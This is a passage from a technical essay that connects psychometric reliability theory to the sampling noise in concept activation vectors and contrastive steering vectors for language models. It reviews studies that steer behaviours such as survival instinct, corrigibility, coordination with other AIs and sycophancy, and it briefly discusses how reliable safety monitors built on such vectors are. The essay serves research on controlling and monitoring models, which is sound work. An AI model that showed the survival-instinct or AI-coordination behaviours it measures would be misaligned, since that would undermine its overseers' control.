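This gives a reliability of 0.65 for 240 trials of each type, close to what Hedge and colleagues found for the Stroop task. It gives 0.14 for 20 of each and 0.80 for 500. The formula is rough because it ignores changes between sessions, but it fits the advice in the Beckman Institute's *Beckman researchers advance individual measures of inhibitory control to improve assessment precision* (2025). Its researchers tested nine people over 36 sessions and estimated that precise individual scores need about 1,000 trials, which take roughly an hour, compared with the 40 suggested for a widely used flanker test.

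A group average avoids the problem because the noise averages out over people as well as trials. Suppose 50 people each do 20 trials of each type, and their true Stroop effects have a standard deviation of 30 ms. Under the formula's assumptions, the standard error of the average effect would be about 11 ms. An average effect of 60 ms would then be unmistakable, although the individual scores would be almost worthless for ranking people.

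Unreliable individual scores make it hard to tell whether people who are good at one task are also good at another. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between the Stroop and flanker effects, or 0.25 after correcting for unreliability. In an example Rouder and colleagues built from typical noise levels, a true correlation of 0.78 shrank to 0.33. The standard correction did not solve the problem. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, its estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. After decades of such studies, it is still unclear whether the tasks measure a common ability to resist distraction.

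Hedge and colleagues think the history of the tasks explains much of this. Experimenters kept the tasks that worked in small samples, and a task works in small samples when people respond to it alike. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, have since tried redesigning the tasks. Hedge and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, points out that nobody has shown that effects found dependably in groups are usually unreliable measures of individuals. Researchers have mostly studied the question with tasks scored by subtraction, which tend to have low reliability anyway. *Replicate Me if You Can* also found exceptions in natural reading, where some effects, such as the extra time people spend on longer words, were both clear in the group and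 stable in individuals. The paper attributes this to the roughly 2,000 words that each person read per session.

### The Overall and Woodward paradox

Statisticians had met the same problem forty years earlier. In *Unreliability of difference scores*, Overall and Woodward (1975) argued that researchers comparing treatments need not worry about the reliability lost through subtraction, because a significance test has the most power (the probability of detecting a real effect) when the difference scores have zero reliability.

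For a fixed number of people, power depends on the standardised effect, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the observed gains. The observed variance is the sum of the true variance and the error variance, so

standardised effect = mean gain / √(true variance + error variance).

Suppose the mean gain is 0.5 and the error variance is 1. If everyone truly gains the same amount, the true variance is 0, so the reliability is 0/(0 + 1) = 0 and the standardised effect is 0.5/√1 = 0.50. If people's true gains have a variance of 1, the reliability rises to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, but the standardised effect falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Detecting the smaller effect with the same power takes about twice as many people.

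Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, explain that reliability depends on the ratio of the true variance to the error variance, while power depends on their sum. Keeping the mean gain at 0.5 shows what this implies:

| True variance | Error variance | Reliability | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
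| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A researcher can't infer anything about power from reliability alone. Gains with a reliability of 0 can be as easy to detect as gains with a reliability of 1, and a reliability of 0.80 can go with an effect of 0.22 or 0.45. Reducing error always makes an average gain easier to detect, but increasing reliability by testing a more varied group makes it harder to detect.

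Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, objected that the reliabilities of the two original tests still affect power. In *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, Overall replied that he and Woodward had said this from the start, and that zero reliability was a deliberately extreme example. Unreliable tests correlate weakly with each other, and subtracting a pretest that correlates weakly with the posttest adds more variance than it removes. If the two tests have equal variances, the gain varies less than the posttest alone only when they correlate above 0.5.

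Krajcsi concludes that there is no paradox in the strict sense, only the confusion of reliability with precision that Collins's example exposed.

### The same instrument in a narrower population

True scores can also have low variance because the people tested are similar, which lowers reliability even if the error variance stays the same. A test with an error variance of 0.25 has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80 in a population whose true scores have a variance of 1. In a population whose true scores have a variance of 0.05, its reliability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 0.17.

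Clark and colleagues describe something similar in the flanker task. One group of researchers reported reliabilities of just 0.29 and 0.14 for the flanker effect on error rates, whereas Hedge and colleagues found 0.72 in their second study. Participants in the low-reliability studies made hardly any errors, so the average effect was below a tenth of a percentage point and there were almost no differences between people to rank. The average effect among Hedge and colleagues' students was about 9 percentage points. Clark and colleagues also cite a visual memory test whose reliability rose steadily from 0.50 to 0.76 as the number of items to remember increased from three to six.

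A monitor deployed on conversations that are nearly all alike could suffer the same loss.

### Comparing one group of people with another

Some researchers concluded from all this that poor reliability is harmless as long as they study groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, argue that this confuses two kinds of group effect. The Stroop effect is a difference between two conditions within one group of people. A difference between patients and healthy people is a difference between groups, and poor reliability shrinks it when researchers express it in standard deviations:

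observed difference = true difference × √reliability.

If patients and healthy people truly differ by 0.5 standard deviations and the measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed difference will be about 0.35. This assumes that the diagnoses are correct, because misdiagnoses shrink the observed difference further.

More error makes both kinds of effect harder to see. They come apart when the *true* variance changes. Overall and Woodward kept the average gain fixed while people became more alike, so the gain stood out more clearly. Karvelis and Diaconescu instead assume that the gap between groups shrinks as people become more alike. If patients are the tenth of a population with the most severe symptoms, halving the spread of symptoms also halves the distance between patients and everyone else. With an error variance of 1, the two assumptions give these results:

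| True variance | Reliability | Average gain fixed at 0.5 points | Group gap fixed at 0.5 true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Karvelis and Diaconescu also apply their assumption to treatment and control groups, where it is less convincing. A treatment might add half a point to everyone's score, however much people differ. If the true variance is 0.25, the true difference is 1 standard deviation, and multiplying by √0.20 gives an observed difference of 0.45, the same as for the average gain. Their formula is still correct, but here reliability falls and the observed effect grows when people differ less.

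Using a score to decide which group a person belongs to is much more demanding than showing that two groups differ. Karvelis and Diaconescu cite a requirement that the groups differ by at least 1.66 standard deviations for a test to identify 80% of patients and clear 80% of healthy people. With a reliability of 0.40, like that of the flanker cost in Hedge and colleagues' first study, the true difference would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations for the measured difference to reach 1.66.

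## How sampling noise changes a concept vector

People who build concept vectors keep only the average activation difference, so they don't need to know which contrast pair has the larger one. They are in the position of a researcher who wants the average Stroop effect, rather than someone who wants to compare individual students, for whom unreliable gain scores are a problem.

To apply the earlier arguments to concept vectors, one has to match the roles correctly:

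| | Gain scores | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| What each difference belongs to | A student | A contrast pair |
| What the researcher wants | Each student's own gain | The average difference over all possible pairs |
| True variation between the differences | The information the researcher wants | Noise |
| Measurement error | Noise | Noise |

True variation in the differences makes gain scores more reliable, but it makes the average over contrast pairs less precise, just as error does. The precision of a concept vector therefore depends on how much the individual differences vary in total, relative to the size of their average, rather than on their reliability.

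A model's activations for a given text don't vary. The noise in a pair's activation difference is therefore anything about that pair, such as its topic or wording, that moves the difference away from the average over all possible pairs.

### How close a vector is to its limit

Write the activation difference of pair i as

xᵢ = μ + eᵢ,

where μ is the average over unlimited pairs of the same kind and eᵢ is the noise in that pair, which averages to zero. The direction of μ is the limiting direction. Adding up the variance of the noise in every dimension gives its total variance, T. The noise ratio, s, compares T with the squared length of μ:

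s = T / ‖μ‖².

If s is 50, the noise in a typical pair is about √50 ≈ 7.1 times as long as μ. In one dimension, s is 1 divided by the square of the standardised effect that determines statistical power.

Averaging n independent pairs gives a vector v = μ + ē, where ē is the average noise. Three steps show how far v points from μ:

1. Averaging divides the total variance by n, so ē has a squared length of about T/n.
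2. If the noise spreads over many dimensions, ē is almost at right angles to μ, just as two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are.
3. μ and ē then form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with v as the longest side. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of v is ‖μ‖² + T/n, or ‖μ‖²(1 + s/n). The cosine of the angle between v and μ is ‖μ‖/‖v‖.

This gives

cosine with the limiting direction = 1/√(1 + s/n).

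Two vectors built from separate sets of n pairs contain separate noise. Their noise terms are almost at right angles to each other as well as to μ, so the dot product of the two vectors is about ‖μ‖². Dividing by their lengths gives

cosine between the two vectors = 1/(1 + s/n).

With s = 50, the formulas give these values:

| Pairs per vector | Cosine with the limiting direction | Cosine between two such vectors |
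|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The last column is the square of the middle one. Two vectors agree with each other less well than either agrees with the limiting direction, because both contain noise. For example, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 between two eight-story vectors. This implies that each had a cosine of about 0.62 to 0.69 with its limiting direction, and that the noise ratio was between 9 and 12.5. With that ratio and 500 stories per side, the formula predicts a cosine of about 0.98 between two vectors, slightly below the actual figure of more than 0.99.

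Noise also makes a vector longer, so a long vector can be a sign of too little data rather than a strong concept. With s = 50, a vector built from 10 pairs is about 2.4 times as long as μ, and one built from 250 pairs is about 1.1 times as long. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as the number of examples grew, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, yet steering improved. Vectors from small datasets also worked best at low multipliers, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the multiplier rose. The noise model may explain this, because adding λv to an activation adds λμ, which is the same however many pairs went into v, plus λē, which is larger when v is built from fewer pairs.

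### Estimating the noise from split halves

Nobody can observe μ directly, but split-half agreement provides an estimate of how close a vector is to it. If the full set has n pairs, each half has n/2, so the two halves should agree at

r = 1/(1 + 2s/n).

Rearranging gives s/n = (1 − r)/(2r). The full vector's squared cosine with the limiting direction is 1/(1 + s/n), and substituting for s/n turns this into

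squared cosine of the full vector with its limit = 2r/(1 + r).

Psychologists call the right-hand side the Spearman-Brown formula. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published it in 1910 to predict the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its halves. Here it predicts the *squared* cosine between the full concept vector and its limit, so the cosine is the square root. If the vectors from the two halves have a cosine of 0.5, the squared cosine is 0.67 and the cosine is 0.82.

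Neuroscientists use the same model to calculate how well any theory could predict a noisy brain recording. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the correlation between the average of n recordings and the noise-free signal as the square root of signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance/n), which is the cosine formula in different notation. One of their estimators, the square root of 2r/(1 + r), requires splitting the data. Another measures the noise variance directly and subtracts it. For a concept vector, this means subtracting T/n from the squared length of v to estimate the squared length of μ. If 100 pairs have a total variance of 100 and their average has a squared length of 5, the squared length of μ is about 5 − 1 = 4, and the cosine is about √(4/5), or 0.89.

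Maier and colleagues warn that the subtraction method underestimates the ceiling when the trials truly differ, for instance because they come from different people. This matters less for concept vectors, because true differences between pairs count as noise when the target is the average over all possible pairs.

The formula also fits measurements from a real language model. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) subtracted the average activation for 256 harmless instructions from the average for 256 harmful requests, at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The separation and spread of the activations imply a noise ratio between about 0.8 and 2.8. The formula used these ratios to predict split-half agreements of 0.978 to 0.994, and the measured values were within 0.0008 of the predictions at every layer. This test used a strong contrast in a single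 model, so it doesn't show that the noise ratio is usually this low, and the eight-story vectors had far more noise.

#### What a cosine between two vectors shows

Researchers often compare two concept vectors to see whether changing something, such as the model or the language of the texts, has changed the vector. A cosine below 1 may reflect a real change or only noise. Varshney discusses a study that compared refusal directions before and after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. The study reported a cosine of 0.996 as evidence that the direction survived, but it did not report how many prompts it used, so readers cannot work out what cosine noise alone would produce.

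In Varshney's test, with 89 prompts of each kind, the direction in a model with 4-bit weights had a cosine of 0.965 with the direction in the original model. Vectors built from separate halves of the prompts within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between splits. Varshney therefore concluded that the direction had moved. With 8-bit weights the cosine with the original was 0.9999, and the test detected no movement. A cosine of 0.965 was evidence of a change here, even though noise alone would be expected to produce a cosine of 0.4 between two eight-story vectors.

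Comparing a vector with another that shares some of its pairs gives a more flattering result. Braun built vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and measured their cosine with a reference vector built from all 500 pairs. The cosine rose with the size of the subset, at noticeably different rates for different behaviours, as the model predicts if s differs between behaviours. But the reference contained every subset's pairs and therefore some of the same noise. For a subset of m pairs out of N, the expected cosine is

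√((1 + s/N)/(1 + s/m)).

With s = 100, a vector from 150 pairs would have a cosine of 0.85 with the 500-pair reference but only 0.77 with the limiting direction. When m equals N, the cosine with the reference is 1, however noisy the data are.

### When the formulas fail

The derivation assumed that the pairs were independent, but pairs on the same topic or from the same template usually share some of their noise. For example, suppose s = 50 and there are 100 pairs spread over 25 topics, four to a topic. If half of the noise variance comes from the topic, averaging the 100 pairs reduces the noise only as much as averaging 40 independent pairs would. The cosine with the limiting direction is then 0.67 instead of 0.82.

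A careless split would hide this. If two of the four pairs on each topic go into each half, both halves contain the same topic noise and agree because of it:

| How the pairs are split | Agreement between halves | Implied cosine of the full vector with its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every topic in both halves | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Each topic in only one half | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Only the second row gives the right answer. Said and colleagues' data have this structure, with 25 topics and four pairs per topic, and they kept all the pairs on a topic in the same half. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement, which they averaged over 100 random splits of the fifteen into groups of seven and eight.

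The formulas also assume that the noise spreads over many dimensions. If it lies mostly along one direction, the average noise in the two halves may point the same way or opposite ways. For example, suppose that each half's average noise is as long as μ and lies along a single line at right angles to it. The cosine between the two vectors is then 1 if the noise points the same way in both halves and 0 if it points opposite ways, whereas the formula gives 0.5. Averaging over many splits makes the estimate steadier, but it cannot correct for an unlucky sample of pairs. Unequal noise across dimensions is less of a problem as long as a few dimensions don't dominate, because the formulas depend on the total variance. Varshney makes this point about the close match in Qwen, where nothing forced the noise to be equal in every dimension.

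The Spearman-Brown formula is not exact for every measure of similarity. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) studies a measure of how similarly two models arrange a set of scenes. For that measure, the formula is exact only if the noise varies in the same directions and proportions as the true differences between scenes. Otherwise it underestimates the benefit of averaging. In a test with video captions, its predictions were only about 0.01 too low.

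Outliers can also distort the vector, because an average gives every pair equal weight. If 49 of 50 pairs had differences exactly equal to μ and the last had an error 50 times as long as μ and at right angles to it, the vector's cosine with μ would be only 0.71. In a simulation in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (2026), the error of an ordinary average grew almost in proportion to the share of outliers, which was tested up to 40%. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that normalising activation differences reduces the influence of unusually large ones. But normalising also changes what the average estimates, because pairs with large differences no longer count for more.

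### What matched pairs contribute

Choosing matched texts can greatly reduce the noise ratio. Suppose the activations for positive texts and for negative texts each have a total variance of 100. Matched texts share their topic and most of their wording, so let the covariance between the two sides of a pair be 90. Suppose also that the squared length of μ is 4.

The variance of a matched difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 90 = 20. For unmatched texts the covariance is zero, so the variance is 200. With 50 texts on each side, the results are:

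| | Variance of a difference | s | Cosine with the limiting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 20 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Unmatched texts | 200 | 50 | 0.71 |

It would take 500 unmatched texts on each side to equal the 50 matched pairs.

In this example the two sides correlate at 0.9. A correlation that high would make a gain score very unreliable, because subtraction would cancel most of the true differences between students. It helps a concept vector, because the differences that cancel are those between topics, which are noise. Linked errors cancel in the same way, as does anything else the two texts in a pair share.

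Shuffling the negative texts among the pairs after choosing them doesn't change the vector or its precision, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. But the shuffled differences would have a variance of about 200, so calculating s from them would make the vector seem much noisier than it is. For the same reason, a split-half test should keep both texts of a pair in the same half.

When texts are unmatched, a large sample on one side cannot make up for a small sample on the other. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the covariance of an unmatched mean-difference vector is Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two groups' covariances and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. In the example above, 50 positive texts and unlimited negative ones would leave a total variance of 100/50 = 2 and a cosine of 0.82, which is better than 0.71 but still well short of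 what 50 matched pairs achieve.

### Concept activation vectors

An older method uses exactly this kind of lopsided comparison. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors to explain the decisions of image classifiers. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the network's activations for both at one layer.
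2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector is at right angles to the boundary between them and points toward the striped side.
3. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether a tiny step along the vector would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra". The rate of change is the picture's *sensitivity* to stripes.
4. Report the fraction of zebra pictures whose sensitivity is positive, known as the TCAV score. A score near 1 means that stripes consistently push the network toward "zebra", and 0.5 means no consistent effect.

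Some researchers replace the classifier in step 2 with a difference of means, which gives an unmatched mean-difference vector. Kim and colleagues warned that even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. They recommended repeating the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and using a *t*-test to check that the average score differs from 0.5.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, asked how much these vectors depend on the random pictures. Their main theorem covers vectors from logistic regression, a common linear classifier. It holds the concept examples fixed and lets the number of random examples, N, grow. If β_N is the vector from N random examples and β_∞ is its limit, then the distribution of

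√N (β_N − β_∞)

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. The total variance of the vector therefore falls in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many random examples cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The theorem assumes that the vector settles down to a limit and shows how fast it does so. It also requires the random examples to surround the concept's average activation on all sides and to include few extreme values. For a difference of means the result is simpler and holds at any sample size: the total variance is exactly that of a single random example, divided by N.

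Wenkmann and Garreau tested the prediction on four kinds of data:

| Data | Task | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Recognising objects | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Tables | Predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 | Male, female |
| Text | Judging whether film reviews are positive | Positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with text | Matching zebra pictures to a caption | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |

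Wenkmann and Garreau varied N, the number of random examples, from 10 to 300 and built 50 vectors at each size, repeating the experiment ten times. They report that variance fell roughly as 1/N in all four kinds of data, but the fit depended on the method. According to the curves they fitted for ResNet-50, an image classifier, going from 10 to 300 examples cut the variance of difference-of-means vectors by a factor of 21 at one layer and 30 at another. A pure 1/N decline would give a factor of 30. For logistic regression at the first of these layers, the factor was only about 7. Vectors trained with another standard classifier, which minimises hinge loss, lost only about a third of their variance. The difference of means also gave the least variance for a given amount of computing, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it to anyone who needs a stable direction.

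#### The noise that the theorem leaves out

The theorem holds the concept examples fixed, so it leaves out the noise they contribute. Two researchers who used the same 50 striped pictures and an unlimited supply of random pictures would get identical vectors. If the numbers from the matching example applied, both vectors would still have a cosine of only 0.82 with the direction that unlimited striped pictures would give. Wenkmann and Garreau chose this setting because labelled concept examples are scarce (a typical concept in a widely used collection has about 50), while random pictures are easy to get. In an additional experiment, they varied the number of concept examples and found that the vectors were generally more stable with more examples. Someone with plenty of random examples will usually benefit more from adding concept examples than from adding random ones.

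The limit also depends on where the random examples come from, so sampling more examples from a badly chosen source brings the vector closer to the wrong limit. Schnoor and colleagues found that by altering the non-concept examples they could push the sensitivities, and with them the TCAV score, up or down.

#### Why the yes/no score can stay unstable

A picture's sensitivity is a dot product with the concept activation vector, so its variance also falls as 1/N. However, Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling while the vector kept improving. They warn that a researcher might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another.

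The score is unstable because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If a picture's true sensitivity is zero, even a tiny amount of noise makes the estimate positive half the time. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points. Using many zebra pictures doesn't solve this, because the same vector scores all of them and borderline pictures can change sign together.

More examples make it easier to detect a weak but real effect. If a picture's true sensitivity is a tenth of the standard deviation a single example would contribute, its estimated sign is correct about 62% of the time with 10 examples, 84% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000. The plateau should therefore appear only when many inputs have true sensitivities at or extremely near zero. This may be why it did not appear in every setting. For difference-of-means vectors, the fitted variance of the score kept falling toward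 zero in several image and text settings.

To reduce this noise, Wenkmann and Garreau advise dividing a fixed supply of random examples among several vectors and averaging their scores, since the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of vectors. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves each vector with fewer examples and more noise. For the weak effect, one vector built from 1,000 examples would give the correct sign 99.9% of the time, while twenty vectors built from 50 examples each would give an average score of only about 0.76.

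One proposal is to compute a single vector from all the examples and replace the yes/no vote with a smooth one, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote. One version has the same average as the method that divides the examples, with roughly a third less variance. Another version estimates the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, this estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is still unstable for neutral concepts. Averaging many separate votes gives a steadier score near 0.5 in that case, but it understates weak effects.

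A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a score passes a threshold has the same weakness. Rebuilding its vector from new contrast pairs could change which inputs near the threshold trigger the alarm, even if the old and new vectors were almost identical.

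## Repeat tests of contrastive steering on many behaviours

Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky and colleagues) introduced contrastive activation addition, their name for steering with a mean-difference vector, and judged it by its average effects. They built vectors for seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, using 290 to 1,000 contrast pairs per behaviour, and tested each vector on 50 new multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour when they subtracted the vector (−1), left the model unchanged (0) or added the vector (+1).

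| Behaviour | 7B, −1 | 7B, 0 | 7B, +1 | 13B, −1 | 13B, 0 | 13B, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
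| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Subtracting the vector lowered the average for every behaviour in both models. Adding it raised the average in 11 of the 14 cases. The exceptions were sycophancy in both models and myopic reward in the smaller one, where adding the vector slightly reduced the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the method steers all seven behaviours consistently, but this holds only when comparing adding the vector with subtracting it. They also chose the layer by measuring effects on the same 50 questions, which probably inflates the results slightly.

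The vectors did not always have the same effect on open-ended answers as on multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 rated how strongly the 7B model's open-ended answers showed each behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the sycophancy vector raised the average rating from 0.58 to 1.26, although it had lowered the multiple-choice average. Adding the refusal vector did not change the average rating of 4.62, although it had raised the multiple-choice average from 0.74 to 0.89.

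As averages, these figures hide any differences between questions.

### Measuring steerability one input at a time

Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions, and at many more behaviours. They used 40 datasets, most of them from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 traits, including political views, personality and the desire for power. Their main models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each dataset they took these steps:

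1. Build a vector from 40% of the questions, use another 10% to choose the layer, and keep the remaining half for testing.
2. Add the vector at the last position of each test question, with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5.
3. For each multiplier λ, record m(λ), the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.
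4. Fit a straight line to the seven values. Its slope is the steerability.

The multipliers are symmetrical around zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is

steerability = Σ λ m(λ) / 7.

Here are three invented inputs:

| Multiplier | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Input B | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
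| Input C | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Input A responds as intended. Input C has a negative slope, so Tan and colleagues would call it anti-steerable. Input B has nearly the same slope as A, but only because subtracting the vector makes the behaviour less likely, as intended. Adding it also makes the behaviour less likely, as it did for the sycophancy averages above.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) instead call an input anti-steerable if adding the vector, usually with a multiplier of 1, lowers the logit difference below its unsteered value. Input B is anti-steerable by that definition but not by Tan and colleagues', so the percentages in the two papers are not strictly comparable.

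The choice of logits over probabilities also matters. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. An average of probabilities therefore shows little of steering's effect on questions where one answer already had a probability near 1.

### How much the effects varied

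For every behaviour that Tan and colleagues tested, steerability varied widely between inputs and some inputs had negative slopes. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs did. Most slopes lay around a single high value on a dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal, while the myopic-reward slopes formed two clusters. On some datasets, one of the clusters was negative.

Braun and colleagues found a similar range using their own definition of anti-steerable inputs. Across 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, the share of such inputs ranged from 3% to 50% and was about a third overall.

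If the effects on a dataset follow a bell curve, this share depends only on the average effect divided by the standard deviation of the effects, the same ratio that determined statistical power in Overall and Woodward's argument. A share of 3% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.9, a third to 0.43, and 50% to zero. At 50%, steering could have tiny effects in both directions, or large opposite effects that cancel. The second case is much worse for anyone who relies on the vector, and the two-cluster datasets suggest that it does occur.

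Adjusting steering strength for each prompt helps only partly. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, set the multiplier according to how similar the prompt's concept vector was to the steering vector. On ten datasets from the same collection, their method improved the logit difference on just over 77% of prompts.

### Biases toward a letter or toward "yes"

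Tan and colleagues suspected that some vectors encoded features of the question format. They had balanced the answer letters, and also the "Yes" and "No" answers where a dataset used them, but steering still worked better for some arrangements than for others. On the neutral-goal dataset, the model was easier to steer when B was the positive answer, while on a self-awareness dataset it was easier to steer when A was. Across datasets, models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No".

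A bias in steerability differs from a language model's tendency to prefer one letter. A model that always favours A by 2 logits adds 2 to every m(λ) when A is the positive answer, which moves the line up without changing its slope. Correcting for this preference would therefore not remove a bias in steerability.

Such a bias can make half the inputs anti-steerable while the average slope stays positive. Suppose each unit of a vector raises the positive answer by 0.5 logits, whatever its letter, and also raises B relative to A by 1. The slope is 1.5 when B is positive and −0.5 when A is positive. The average slope is 0.5, but the inputs form two clusters, one of which has a negative slope.

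The source of the bias is less clear. Balanced pairs should not produce it, so perhaps the model responds differently to the same vector when the answers swap positions. The question format accounted for much of the variance on some datasets, but on many others most of the variance remained unexplained.

### A stable vector with unstable effects

Tan and colleagues used one fixed vector for all the test inputs in a dataset, so differences between inputs show how the model responds to that vector in different contexts. They don't show whether the vector is noisy, meaning that it would change if it were built from new pairs.

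Braun and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from random samples of pairs. Vectors from 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99 with each other, while those from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely. The larger samples probably shared some pairs, because each dataset has only 1,000, but that cannot explain much of the agreement. Even if the samples came from a pool of only 500, the noise formula implies that two vectors built from 200 pairs each, with none in common, would have a cosine of about 0.98. Despite this agreement, steering moved a third of inputs the wrong way.

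A model computes the same logits whenever it processes the same text, so the slope for a given vector and exact wording contains no random error. The spread in slopes is therefore true variance, and on some inputs the true effect is negative. This is almost the reverse of the Stroop task, in which nearly everyone shows the effect but each person's score is noisy. Averaging over more contrast pairs would make the vector more precise, but steering would still have the wrong effect on those inputs.

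Changing the kind of pair, however, can greatly change a vector's direction. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats, some of which included five worked examples or an instruction to show the behaviour. Cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors steered about equally well on average. Each format apparently has its own limiting direction, and two vectors can have similar average effects without pointing the same way.

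### Changed prompts, other models and free text

Users and developers write their own instructions, so a steering vector has to work under prompts other than the ones used to build it. Tan and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", into the user's message or the system message (the developer's standing instructions). Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under the changed prompts, with a rank correlation in steerability of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

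A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if every slope fell by half. Average steerability did fall under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the new prompt had a larger effect on the model's unsteered behaviour, although this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is a drawback for a control method, because people most need steering when a model does not already behave as they want.

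Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under changed ones. Tan and colleagues also found high correlations with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. That seems fair for the rankings, but each dataset combines a behaviour with one particular set of machine-written questions about it, so the correlations cannot show whether a dataset is hard to steer because of the behaviour or because its questions are poor.

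Multiple-choice tests may also overstate how well the method works. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied Panickssery and colleagues' vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat on open-ended prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 had written one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that did not. A good vector should make the first more likely and the second less likely. The myopia vector made both less likely, and the corrigibility vector did little to promote corrigible text.

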